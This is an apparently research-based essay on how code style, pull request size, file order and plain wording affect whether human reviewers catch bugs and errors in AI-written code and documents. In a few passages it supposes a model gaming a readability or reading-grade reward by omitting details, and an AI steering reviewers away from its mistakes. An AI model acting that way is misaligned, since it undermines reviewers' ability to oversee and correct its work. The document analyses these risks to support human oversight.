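Some code is easy to read but also easy to misread. In *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017) looked for the smallest patterns that cause misreading, which they called atoms of confusion. They took candidates from code known to be confusing, including winners of a contest for writing obscure C programs, and paired each with a plainer version that did the same thing. In the first experiment, 73 participants misunderstood code significantly more often when it contained the patterns. A second experiment, with 43 participants, tested the effect of removing the patterns from larger programs.

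One of the patterns combines two steps in a single statement. Suppose a shop numbers its orders and stores the number of the latest order in `lastNumber`. The latest order is number 7, so the next one should be number 8. An AI writes this Java code:

```java
int lastNumber = 7;
int orderNumber = lastNumber++;
```

The expression `lastNumber++` adds 1 to `lastNumber` but gives the old value, so the computer raises `lastNumber` from 7 to 8 and stores 7 in `orderNumber`. Two customers now have order number 7. Java also has `++lastNumber`, which gives the new value, and a reviewer who confuses the two will think `orderNumber` is 8 and approve the code.

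The plainer version separates the steps:

```java
int orderNumber = lastNumber;
lastNumber += 1;
```

It has the same bug, but now the first line plainly gives the new order the number of the previous one.

*Atoms of Confusion in Java* (Langhout and Aniche, 2021) tested this pattern and 13 others on 132 computer science students. Each student was asked to predict the output of seven short programs, some with a confusing pattern and some with the plainer equivalent. The students were wrong 37% of the time with the patterns (145 of 390 answers) and 13% without them (55 of 410). They then saw pairs of programs side by side and said which version was more confusing. The table shows eight of the patterns.

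| Pattern | Wrong answers with the pattern | Wrong answers with the plainer version | Students who called the pattern more confusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a variable and then increasing it in one statement (`a = b++`) | 17 of 31 (55%) | 3 of 35 (9%) | 66% |
| A logical expression doing the work of an if-statement | 22 of 27 (81%) | 8 of 28 (29%) | 56% |
| A number with a leading zero (`013`, which means 11) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 28% |
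| Converting a decimal to a whole number (`(int) 1.99f`, which gives 1) | 13 of 23 (57%) | 1 of 19 (5%) | 29% |
| Omitted curly braces | 13 of 32 (41%) | 4 of 31 (13%) | 93% |
| Missing indentation, without braces | 17 of 33 (52%) | 0 of 26 (0%) | 57% |
| Wrong or missing indentation, with braces | 2 of 33 (6%) | 0 of 24 (0%) | 73% |
| Arithmetic in place of a logical test | 4 of 28 (14%) | 0 of 41 (0%) | 71% |

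The paper's headline claim is that students were between 2.7 and 56 times more likely to make mistakes with seven of the patterns. Those figures are odds ratios, which compare the ratio of wrong to right answers in each version, and they exaggerate the difference in error rates when errors are common. For `a = ++b`, the odds ratio was 2.7, but the share of wrong answers rose from 27% to 50%, which is less than double. The odds ratio of 56 is for missing indentation without braces, and it is based on so few answers that the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 999.

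Students' opinions of the code were a poor guide to their errors. Most disliked the arithmetic pattern, but few misread it, and the difference in errors was not statistically significant. Java treats a number with a leading zero as base 8, so `013` means 11 in decimal. Most students misread the number with a leading zero, yet only 28% picked it as the more confusing version. Langhout and Aniche noticed that students answered one of these questions quite fast, which suggests they jumped to the wrong conclusion. Such patterns are particularly bad for review because nothing prompts the reader to slow down.

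In an experiment with 220 professional programmers, Ajami and colleagues also found no relation between how long people took to understand a snippet and how often they got it wrong. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) suggests this is because time reflects how difficult the code is, while errors reflect how far it departs from what the reader expects. This would also explain why cognitive complexity predicts time but not correctness. If this is right, style constraints that simplify code will mainly save reviewers time, while those that remove misleading patterns will do more to prevent wrong approvals.

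Students may be easier to confuse than professional reviewers, and 60% of those who gave their background were in their first year. But experience doesn't fully prevent confusion. In a later study, Gopstein and colleagues listened to 14 students and professionals think aloud while working through such patterns. Some didn't know the pattern, but others knew it and misremembered its meaning or weren't paying attention.

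The patterns are also common. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) found one every 23 lines on average in 14 large C and C++ projects. According to *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026), changes that fixed bugs were 1.25 times more likely than other changes to remove such a pattern, but this correlation is modest and doesn't show that the patterns cause bugs.

Programmers often leave confusing code patterns in place even when they recognise them. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) cites a survey in which many were reluctant to rewrite code that already worked. This reluctance matters less when an AI writes the code, since it can use the plainer version from the start. The patterns are therefore a good target for a style constraint, even though predicting a program's output is a different task from finding its bugs.

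### Indentation, nesting and comments

Indentation shows which statements belong together. In Langhout and Aniche's experiment, missing indentation caused many errors when the code lacked braces, but few when braces marked where each block began and ended. The two results come from different programs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that readers need some reliable sign of the structure, not necessarily indentation. Automatic formatters can easily add indentation, so there is little reason to train a model to do it.

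Research on layout also relies heavily on opinion. Among the studies that Oliveira and colleagues reviewed, 86% of those only on layout asked people what they thought of the code, compared with 43% of those only on its wording and structure. Dos Santos and Gerosa, for example, tested 11 style rules by showing people two versions of the same code and asking which was more readable. For seven of the rules, people favored the version that followed the rule. This is a reasonable way to learn what programmers like, but the arithmetic pattern and the leading zero show that their preferences can be a poor guide to the mistakes they make.

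The evidence on nesting is limited. Kasto and colleagues analysed exam answers from an introductory Java course and found that students were worse at working out the output of more deeply nested code. Nesting was not significantly related to how well they explained the code's purpose. The exam didn't include flatter versions of the same questions, so the nested ones may have been harder for other reasons.

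Removing nesting can also make code harder to understand. A programmer can replace an if-statement with a logical expression, because Java skips the second half of an expression such as `a || b` when the first half determines the result. This makes the code shorter and flatter, but 81% of the students' answers about it were wrong, compared with 29% for the ordinary version. One student still preferred the compressed code because they disliked nested loops and if-statements. A rule against nesting should therefore include what may replace it.

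Comments are harder to assess. Oliveira and colleagues left them out of their review. In both experiments that tested how names affect finding defects, a comment above the code described its purpose. Without that description, participants couldn't have known the code was wrong, since putting brackets in one list rather than another is a bug only if the code was meant to do something else. But every version had the comment, so the experiments can't show how many more defects people find with one.

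When an AI writes both the code and the comment, both can contain the same mistake. The shop's policy is that orders of €50 or more ship free, but the comment "free shipping above €50" would match the incorrect code. A reviewer who compared the two would become more confident in the code and approve it.

### What a reward for readable code should measure

These results make a general readability score a poor choice of reward. Such scores predict whether people will like a short snippet, and some of the features they use conflict with the experimental evidence. Buse and Weimer's model gives code with long lines a lower score, and descriptive names make lines longer. The software that calculates its score also tends to return 0 for anything much longer than seven lines, according to Holst and Dobslaw, so most real functions would earn no reward. A model could also learn to raise even a better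 score without making the code clearer.

A simple reward for brevity would be worse, because it would favour single-letter names over words, `a = b++` over two separate statements, and omitted braces over complete ones. People search more slowly or make more mistakes with each of these shorter forms. Removing code that does nothing is still useful, but these experiments give no reason to reward a lower character count.

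Rules against particular patterns have better support. Software can reliably detect `a = b++` or a missing brace, and the plainer version does the same job, so following the rule need not make the program less accurate. Names are harder to check because a person or another model has to judge whether each one describes what the code does.

A developer could also measure readers directly. *NRevisit* (Hao, 2025) tracked where 35 programmers looked and counted how often they returned to each region of the code. The counts correlated strongly (0.91 to 0.99) with cognitive load measured by EEG. This method doesn't assume that all programmers find the same code difficult, but it needs a person to read every sample, which is far too slow to score all the outputs in a training run.

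Language models could be a cheaper way to find confusing code. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* cites a comparison in which code was hardest for language models to predict at the same points where people's brain responses to confusing patterns were strongest. A developer could use this prediction difficulty to find lines worth rewriting. Brain responses and prediction difficulty both measure effort or confusion rather than the reviewer's verdict, so the developer would have to check separately that reducing them helps people catch more bugs.

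The gains for AI output may be smaller than the experiments suggest. The experiments on names and confusing patterns all used human-written code and mostly compared good style with deliberately bad style. A model that already writes `customer` instead of `a` has less room to improve. Readability also does little to help reviewers notice missing code, such as the error handling that Cotroneo and colleagues suspected AI code often lacks.

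## Do reviewers find more bugs in small, well-divided changes?

Reviewers catch a larger share of the bugs in a small change than in a large one, but splitting a large change into pieces may not help them as much. When researchers tried this with planted defects, reviewers raised fewer false alarms but found no more of the defects. Splitting can also separate two pieces of code that a reviewer needs to compare.

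### Small changes and large ones

The 50 developers in the experiment by Baum and colleagues found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the two large changes. Size may not explain the whole gap, because the changes contained different defects. The researchers therefore planted the same kind of mistake, a call that passes two values in the wrong order, in the small change and one of the large ones. In the small change, 76% of the developers found it. That large change had two such mistakes; 38% of the developers found one and 32% found the other.

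Everyone reviewed the small change first, but tiredness probably explains little of the difference, because developers who reached that large change last found the swapped values about as often as those who reached it second. Another 37 people gave up during one of the large reviews. On average they had done worse than the others on the small change, so the difference might have been larger if they had carried on.

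The developers also read the large changes much faster. The speeds below are the number of lines on the screen divided by the average review time.

| Change | Lines shown | Average time | Lines per hour | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 8.5 minutes | 219 | 59% |
| Large, with more complex logic | 233 | 26.9 minutes | 520 | 35% |
| Large, with much code moved from one place to another | 490 | 23.9 minutes | 1,233 | 35% |

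Some of the extra speed was reasonable, because readers can read moved code quickly. Line count is a rough measure of difficulty, since the catch rate was the same for 233 lines as for 490.

Time may be the main reason that small changes did better. Baum and colleagues tested several factors that might predict the total number of defects a developer found, and only review time was a strong enough predictor to stay in their statistical model. Each extra 15 minutes was associated with about one more defect found. This is a correlation, and conscientious people may both take longer and find more. But the developers spent 24 minutes on the 490-line change, which would have taken over two hours at the speed of the small review.

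A team that splits a large change might therefore catch more bugs because its reviewers spend more time on each line. That would be useful, but reviews would take longer overall. The experiment can't show whether splitting would help reviewers who still had only 24 minutes.

Another possible explanation is that large changes overload working memory. Forty-five of the developers took a test in which they had to remember letters while doing arithmetic. If overload were the problem, the lowest scorers' catch rates should have fallen the most on large changes, but they did not fall significantly more than anyone else's. Baum and colleagues couldn't tell whether the developers were overloaded or had just decided not to put in the effort. The difference matters for style constraints, because a clearer layout can reduce overload but may do little for a reviewer who doesn't want to spend two hours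 reading.

### Splitting a change by purpose

The reviewer of a split change has just as much code to read, but each piece is meant to be easier to understand because it does only one thing.

*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested whether reviewers find more bugs when a change is divided. The participants were 12 professional developers and 16 students, who reviewed a change to a simple arcade game written in Java. One part of the change gave an enemy new behaviour. The other was a refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does, and it moved a method that every enemy had into one shared place. The whole change was about 100 lines in seven files, with three planted defects. Half the participants received both parts in one pull request, and the other half received each part in a separate pull request.

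| | One pull request (14 reviewers) | Two pull requests (14 reviewers) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 (48%) | 17 (40%) | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes | 0.66 |

With just 28 reviewers, the result for defects is compatible with either a useful benefit or some harm. Only one reviewer found the third defect, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the other two.

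The drop in false alarms is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. It is based on only seven comments and would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing three kinds of comment. The drop may have occurred because reviewers of the split version opened more of the surrounding files before commenting, as screen recordings show. One reviewer of the combined version wrongly complained that only one class used a certain method. Checking the other enemy classes, which also used it, would have prevented the mistake.

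The reviewers of the split version raised fewer false alarms and found slightly fewer defects, which could also mean that they were more cautious about reporting problems. However, reviewers who were reluctant to comment would be unlikely to make 19 suggestions, as these did. Di Biase and colleagues count the extra suggestions as a benefit of splitting, but the difference was not significant and could be due to a few prolific reviewers.

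An earlier study by Tao and Kim, which di Biase and colleagues wanted to replicate, had a more favourable result. Eighteen students answered questions about twelve changes, half in the usual form and half divided by a tool. Their answers scored 18% higher on the divided changes, in a similar amount of time. However, most of the questions were about what a change did, and only a few required the students to look for something wrong. The study also used only changes that the tool had divided well.

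The two results are therefore compatible. Splitting may help people understand a change without helping them find its bugs. Di Biase and colleagues also tested understanding and found no difference, but both groups generally answered the questions correctly, so the questions may have been too easy to reveal one.

Neither study used large changes. The changes in Tao and Kim's study averaged 38 changed lines, and a reviewer can probably keep track of two purposes in a 100-line change. Splitting could matter more for a coding agent's 1,000-line pull request that combines three purposes, but these experiments can't show that it does.

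### Errors that fall between the parts

Modularity makes each part of a program easier to read, but some errors are not in any one part. Suppose the shop charges €5 to send a parcel of up to 2 kg and €9 for anything heavier. An AI writes this:

```python
def shipping(items):
    grams = sum(item.grams for item in items)
    return 5 if grams <= 2 else 9
```

The last line compares a weight in grams with a limit in kilograms, so the shop charges €9 for every parcel heavier than two grams. A reviewer has a good chance of noticing, because `grams <= 2` looks odd.

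Now suppose the AI follows a rule that each function must do one job, and puts the functions in different files:

```python
# parcels.py
def weight(items):
    return sum(item.grams for item in items)

# rates.py
def shipping(weight):
    return 5 if weight <= 2 else 9

# checkout.py
cost = shipping(weight(items))
```

The program still has the same mistake, but every line now looks reasonable. The first function correctly adds up the weights, and the second correctly applies the shop's rates to a weight in kilograms. The error has become a delocalised defect, because a reviewer has to remember the unit from one file while reading another to find it. If the AI submits the files in separate pull requests, two reviewers could each approve a correct function without seeing the mistake.

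The term "delocalised" comes from research on object-oriented programming, which divides a program into many small units of data and code. In *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code* (2002), Dunsmore describes an experiment in which 47 computer science students looked for defects in about 200 lines of Java. The code extended a library system they had already worked on. *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, by Dunsmore, Roper and Wood, reports that many of the hardest defects to find were delocalised. Dunsmore blames several features of object-oriented code for scattering related information, including the use of small methods, which a rule about modularity requires.

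The students did not see the same defects in undivided code, so the experiment doesn't prove that the scattering made them hard to find. The results from Baum and colleagues suggest that distance matters more than division. Their averages give these catch rates for delocalised defects and for all the others:

| Change | Delocalised defects caught | Other defects caught |
|---|---|---|
| Small (31 lines) | 76% (of 1) | 50% (of 2) |
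| Large (490 lines) | 35% (of 2) | 35% (of 7) |
| Large (233 lines) | 21% (of 3) | 41% (of 7) |

In the small change, developers found the delocalised defect more often than any other. They had to compare a method with the line that called it, but both were close together in a very short review. In one of the large changes, delocalised defects were no easier to find than the rest, and in the other, developers found them only half as often. There are few defects in each group and they differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

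A good working memory seems to help a reviewer connect distant pieces of code, but some developers who scored high on the memory test still found few delocalised defects.

If distance is the problem, a modularity rule should also say what has to stay together. A function and the code that calls it belong in the same pull request, preferably next to each other. Names can help as well. If the AI had called its functions `weight_in_grams` and `shipping_for_kilograms`, the line in `checkout.py` would read:

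```python
cost = shipping_for_kilograms(weight_in_grams(items))
```

Both units now appear on one line, so a reviewer can see the mismatch without opening the other files. This benefit is a stronger reason to use descriptive names than faster reading. The naming experiments by Hofmeister and colleagues and by Schankin and colleagues used short pieces of code, so they could not measure it.

### The order in which reviewers see the files

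GitHub, the most popular site for hosting code, lists the files in a change alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top.

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, looked at 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files later in a pull request received fewer comments. This was still true after they adjusted for the number of changed lines and for whether a file contained tests. But later files might have had fewer problems, so the researchers also ran an experiment.

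In the experiment, 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed five files of similar length. The first and last files each contained a defect, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half the participants. One defect resembled the shop's mistake with €50 orders. According to a comment, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get a 10% discount, but the code gave it only to those above level 2. The other defect was a missing `break`, a command that stops Java from continuing into the next case in a list. Without it, the program calculated the UK shipping cost and then doubled it.

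| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount at level 2 | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 0.011 |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 0.346 |

When the file containing the discount error came last, the share of reviewers who found the error fell by 25 percentage points, or about two fifths. The paper's headline figure is a 64% reduction in the odds of finding it, which makes the difference look larger than it was, as the odds ratios for confusing patterns did.

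The effect for the missing `break` was in the same direction but could easily be chance. The missing `break` may also be a different kind of error from the discount error. A reader who knows the pattern can spot a missing `break` from the code alone, but finding the discount error requires comparing the code with the comment. That comparison might be the first thing tired or hurried reviewers skip. This explanation is a guess, since there is only one example of each kind of error.

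Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet about three quarters of them said a defect's position had not affected whether they found it.

Developers are more worried about file order when asked about it in general. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) surveyed 1,355 developers in *Breaking the Alphabet*. Only 10% thought alphabetical order was best, and 64% were concerned that it might make them miss bugs. These are opinions, though, and the experiment shows that people are poor judges of how file order affects their own reviews.

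Baum and colleagues tested a more ambitious idea, putting related pieces of code next to each other and showing information before the reader needs it. They compared orders that followed these principles with orders that broke them. The median developer found 10.1 defects per hour with the better orders and 7.0 with the worse ones, but the averages were much closer, at 9.9 and 9.1. None of the differences was statistically significant. Twenty-six developers found the worse order more complicated, compared with 13 who found the better one more complicated.

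File order is still a promising target for a style constraint, because changing it doesn't alter the code and so can't make the program worse. An AI could begin its pull request description by naming the file that most needs attention. But the benefit depends on the AI choosing well, because reviewers may give less attention to a file that has been moved down. If the AI doesn't know where its mistakes are, it could direct reviewers away from them.

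### What project records can show about size

Experiments on code review are small, and participants know they are being studied. Records of real projects avoid both problems, but they can't show whether the size of a change causes reviewers to miss bugs.

In the largest such study, *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) collected 330,343 pull requests that each changed at least two files. For each file, they looked at the next pull request that changed it. If that pull request included a bug fix to the file, they assumed the earlier review had missed a bug, which they called a latent bug. They identified fixes by searching developers' notes for words such as "bug", "fix" and "crash".

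By this measure, the latent-bug rate was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35% for those with ten, and above 59% for those with 20 or more. Rahman and colleagues suggest that reviewers have too little context in very small changes and too much to read in very large ones. That would fit the worry about delocalised defects, but the numbers have several other possible explanations.

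Developers choose the size of their changes. Many small pull requests may be urgent repairs to fragile files that will soon need another repair, however good the review. Medium-sized changes may also have contained fewer bugs to begin with, so fewer could get through even if people reviewed them less well.

The measure of latent bugs is also doubtful. A fix may repair a problem that existed long before the last pull request, or one that no reviewer could have foreseen. The sample includes only files that developers changed again, so a rate of 60% means that 60% of the next changes to those files included a fix, not that 60% of reviewed files had bugs.

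The rate at exactly ten files is far below the overall rate of 57%, but it's hard to see why reviewers would be so much better with ten files than with two or 20. A few projects that regularly make routine ten-file changes could produce this dip. Rahman and colleagues warn against treating ten as the ideal number, and the overall association between size and latent bugs was weak (0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1).

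The same study found a slight rise in latent bugs further down the file list, from 56.7% for the first file to 61.5% for the thirtieth. But only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so this comparison mixes the effect of position with the effect of size. Alphabetical order also tends to group files by folder, and some folders contain riskier code than others.

Files that later needed a fix had been slightly more likely to receive comments in the earlier review, so comments weren't a sign that a file was safe. Reviewers may have recognised the difficult files and still missed some of their bugs. With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that a given file would receive a comment fell by about 9%, which is consistent with reviewers paying less attention to each file in larger changes. This doesn't show that they missed more bugs, since a file without comments may have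 been correct.

A stronger study would randomly give reviewers each real change either whole or split into several pieces, then track the bugs they missed. AI agents make this easier to arrange, because an agent can prepare both versions of a change with little effort.

### How much code can a person review?

Many guides advise developers to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. The advice goes back to a study of code reviews at Cisco Systems by SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software. Reviewers reported fewer defects per line when changes were larger. Nobody had planted defects, though, so the study couldn't measure what share the reviewers caught. Larger changes may have contained fewer defects per line to begin with, for instance because they included more moved or repetitive code.

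The advice to keep changes small is broadly right, but reviewers don't suddenly become less effective at 400 lines. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, the smaller of the two large changes had 233 lines, well within the recommended range, and reviewers missed 65% of its defects.

Limits on speed are older and stricter. They come from formal inspections, in which people read the code closely on their own and then met to discuss it. Dunsmore cites three such limits. Fagan, who introduced formal inspections in the 1970s, recommended at most 125 statements an hour, not counting comments. Weller recommended no more than 200 lines an hour, based on over 400 inspections. Gilb and Graham's limit was a page and a half an hour, or about 90 lines. These limits differ by a factor of two, but 400 lines an hour would exceed all of them.

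AI agents now produce code at a rate that makes any of these limits hard to keep. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The original had about 535,000 lines. The work took 11 days, with one engineer supervising. If the new version is about as long as the old one, reading it once would take this long:

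| Reading speed | Hours to read 535,000 lines |
|---|---|
| 400 lines an hour | 1,340 |
| 200 lines an hour (Weller) | 2,680 |
| 125 lines an hour (Fagan, counting each statement as a line) | 4,280 |
| 90 lines an hour (Gilb and Graham) | 5,940 |

Even at 400 lines an hour, one person would need about eight months of full-time reading. To finish within the 11 days, they would have to read 100 lines a minute for eight hours a day.

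Splitting the program into small pull requests would not reduce the total reading time. A style constraint that made the program a fifth shorter would, but reading it would still take 1,070 hours. With a program this large, people can read only selected parts and have to rely on automatic tests for the rest. This works better for a translation than for new code, because the tests can check whether the new program behaves like the old one.

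## Does plain language help readers find mistakes in documents?

A team can test a program without reading all of it, but nobody can run a contract or a business report, so mistakes in these documents get through unless a reader notices them. Plain language helps people understand and remember such documents, even when they are experts in the subject. The evidence that it helps them find mistakes is much weaker. In the experiment closest to this question, nobody noticed that one fairly clear sentence was wrong.

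### What plain-language rules require

Most plain-language guides ask for short sentences, common words and the active voice ("the manager approves refunds" rather than "refunds are approved"). They also advise against putting one clause in the middle of another, which linguists call centre-embedding. Suppose an AI drafts this sentence for the shop's returns policy:

> A refund is available for 14 days after delivery. The shop pays it to the customer's card, or as store credit if the customer paid by voucher.

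The reader has to hold "a refund" in memory for 18 words before finding out what the sentence is about. A plain version would be:

> Customers can get a refund for 14 days after delivery. The shop pays it to their card. Customers who paid by voucher get store credit instead.

If the shop actually allows 30 days, both versions are wrong. The time limit is easier to find in the second, but a reader still has to know the real limit and recall it to notice that 14 days is wrong.

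Readability formulas are a poor substitute for these rules. The best known, Flesch–Kincaid, estimates the US school grade that a reader needs to have reached:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

It takes no account of grammar or meaning, which leads to scores like these:

| Text | Grade |
|---|---|
| The shift manager must approve large refunds. | 5.7 |
| Large refunds must be approved. | 2.9 |
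| The website crashed because an update had filled the server's disk. | 4.8 |
| The website crashed. An update had filled the server's disk. | 1.7 |

In each pair, the second version scores about three grades easier because it leaves something out. The passive sentence omits who approves large refunds, and the two short sentences omit that the update caused the crash. A reviewer would particularly want to check those details, but a model rewarded for a low reading-grade score could learn to leave them out.

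Better measures of text complexity exist, but they are complicated. *A hybrid model of complexity estimation* describes a system for Russian legal texts that combines a neural network with 130 measures, including syntax, coherence and references to other legal documents. Even a good estimate of complexity would not show whether readers catch more mistakes in simpler texts.

### Plain wording helps even expert readers

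Contracts provide some of the clearest evidence on comprehension. In *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (2022), Martínez, Mollica and Gibson analysed about 10 million words and found that contracts have unusually high proportions of rare jargon, centre-embedded clauses, passives and odd capitalisation. They also tested 108 people on contract extracts with and without these features. People understood and remembered less of the extracts with the features, and centre-embedding reduced recall more than the others did.

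Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don't Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* reports that the researchers then gave the same kind of test to 105 US lawyers. According to *Even lawyers don't like legalese* (2023), an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the lawyers recalled about 45% of what they read in the original wording and over 50% in plain English. In the earlier test, non-lawyers recalled about 38% in the original wording and between 45% and 50% in plain English, so with plain wording they did about as well as lawyers reading legalese.

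A second group of lawyers rated the plain contracts as better in quality, just as enforceable and more likely to get a client's signature. Better recall could plausibly help readers find some mistakes, such as a clause that contradicts another one ten pages earlier, but nobody in the study had to look for mistakes.

The results for health information are less consistent. *Beyond Readability* tested more coherent rewrites of two medical texts. People remembered more of the rewritten notes from a patient's visit, but rewriting had lengthened those notes from 326 words to 1,219. For a document about a clinical trial, the median number of statements people recalled rose only from 9.0 to 10.5, and their error rate stayed the same.

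Both results matter for review. A clearer document may have to be longer, which gives the reviewer more to read and conflicts with a rule to be concise. People can also remember more of a text without making fewer mistakes about what it says.

### What readers miss in passive sentences

Researchers can look more closely at what people misread in software requirements, which state what a program must do. Other people write code and tests from each requirement, so researchers can compare the code and tests with what the requirement's writer meant. There are many style rules for requirements, but few are backed by evidence. *A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements* (Frattini, Fucci and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 57 studies that proposed such rules. Only 11 of the studies offered any evidence that breaking the rules causes problems later.

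The rule against the passive voice is an exception. In an experiment by Femmer and colleagues, 15 people at a university, mostly students, each read seven one-sentence requirements. Seven people read them in the active voice and eight in the passive. For each requirement, they drew a diagram of the people and things involved and the relationships between them. Across all seven diagrams, the active-voice readers missed an average of 4.14 relationships, while the passive-voice readers missed 7.88. The groups differed less in how many people and things they missed, and those differences could easily be due to chance.

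The passive sentences also contained less information. One active requirement was for a system to return search results within 30 seconds. The passive version had the same time limit but didn't mention the system. Readers may therefore have missed relationships because the text omitted one side of them. A passive sentence that named the system, such as "the results shall be returned by the system", might have caused no trouble.

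Frattini, Fucci and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a smaller and much less certain effect of passive wording. They adjusted for readers' skill and experience, the difficulty of each sentence, and the number of people and things each reader had missed. The last adjustment may hide part of the harm. If passive wording makes a reader overlook the system, it also makes the reader miss the system's relationships, and the adjustment can remove those misses from the estimated effect.

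*Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses* (Frattini, Fischbach and colleagues, 2024) compares this analysis with one without adjustments, and with a later experiment in which 25 people, mostly from industry, read both active and passive sentences. The table shows how often each statistical model predicts that a reader will miss more or fewer relationships when a sentence is passive.

| Data and analysis | More missed | Fewer missed | No difference |
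|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people, no adjustments | 51% | 15% | 34% |
| 15 people, with adjustments | 34% | 17% | 48% |
| 25 people, with adjustments | 45% | 25% | 30% |

In all three rows, passive wording does harm more often than it helps, but it often makes no difference. The experiments used single sentences without context, so the effect is probably smaller in a full document. When Krisch and Houdek asked experts in the car industry to judge real requirements, the experts found most passive sentences unproblematic because the surrounding text supplied the missing information.

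These experiments measured how completely people understood correct requirements. The active voice might also help reviewers find mistakes in AI output, though the experiments didn't test this. "Large refunds must be approved" leaves out who must approve them. If the AI writes "The shift manager must approve large refunds" and the shop's policy requires the finance director, a reviewer can check the named approver against the policy. But a model required to use the active voice might invent an approver, so it should also be allowed to write that its instructions don't name one.

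### Understanding a sentence without noticing that it is wrong

Mund, Femmer and colleagues (2017), in *Does Quality of Requirements Specifications matter?*, planted errors in requirements and varied their wording. They took three parts of a company's 21-page specification and gave 41 students 45 minutes to write tests for the software it described. About half the students received a version of the first part with two planted errors.

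One altered requirement was absurd: the system should show an error message if the data is complete and valid. Of the students who received it, 80% noticed the problem, but only 47% wrote a test for the correct behaviour.

The other error was more subtle, and none of the students noticed it. In the original, a human case handler had to approve each record before it was activated. The altered version read, "Data records must then be checked by a plausibility algorithm and are activated afterwards."

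Before the task, about half of the students had attended a briefing on how the company worked, which covered the correct procedure in both cases. The briefed students were no more likely than the others to notice the subtle error, and only slightly more likely to notice the absurd one (83% compared with 78%).

Plainer wording probably wouldn't have helped them. The sentence "An algorithm then checks the records and activates them" is wrong even though it is short and active. A reader who understands the sentence with the absurd error needs little more than common sense to reject it, but to catch the subtle error they have to remember a fact from outside the document and think to compare it with the text.

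That explanation rests on one example of each kind of error. The students were also asked to write tests, not to look for mistakes, and they couldn't ask questions. Some of the briefed students may have noticed the conflict and assumed the written requirement was more up to date. A professional reviewer who expected errors might have done better.

Mund and colleagues rewrote five positive requirements as negative ones with the same meaning. For example, "The user must enter at least one character" became "The user is not allowed to enter zero characters." Students who tested a requirement tested it correctly about equally often, 90% of the time with positive wording and 93% with negative. They failed to test it in 38% of cases with positive wording and 51% with negative, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Overlooking a requirement is a serious mistake for a tester, so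 a larger experiment would be worthwhile.

A breach of a style rule is a weak sign that something is wrong, which matters if reviewers spend their time looking for breaches. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked 34 students to find nine kinds of flaw in the requirements for two video games. Some flaws were matters of wording, such as passives, vague pronouns and negatives, while others were contradictions or conflicting numbers. The requirement that a snake must not collide with the side of the board counted as flawed because it contains a negative, but the researchers themselves classed it as harmless.

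Each student inspected one document alone and the other with ChatGPT. They scored about 8% lower at finding the flaws with ChatGPT, although the uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlapped, and they were no faster. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old, so current models might help more. Students who started without ChatGPT improved by about 12% from the first document to the second, compared with 7% for those who started with it. The score combined all nine kinds of flaw, so we can't tell from it whether ChatGPT made students worse at finding contradictions.

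### Experts miss most planted errors in scientific papers

Students may miss errors because they are inexperienced. Medical journals provide a test of this, because they send papers to experts whose job is to find faults.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. Each paper contained nine major and five minor planted errors. Some reviewers received training after the first paper, either face to face or from a self-taught package, and the rest received none.

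| Paper | Major errors found, of 9 | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| First (before training) | 2.58 | 29% |
| Second | 2.71 | 30% |
| Third | 3.0 | 33% |

Training had only a slight effect. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, also concludes from a wider set of studies that training may slightly improve error detection. The gain may not last. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* describes one journal's self-taught training package whose small benefit had disappeared after six months.

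Reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error. This flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments can make the comparison unfair. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject the paper.

Some reviewers may have seen more errors than they reported, since a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. But this is unlikely to explain most of the missed errors, because the reviewers who didn't reject the papers found fewer errors than those who did.

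An earlier experiment by Godlee, Gale and Martyn, reported in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), had a similar result. They added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, then sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on a median of two weaknesses, and nobody commented on more than five. Whether reviewers knew who had written the paper or had to sign their reports made no significant difference. One group didn't know they were in an experiment and did about as well as the others, so the low scores don't seem to come from reviewers taking a test less seriously than real work.

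Reviewers also miss errors that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

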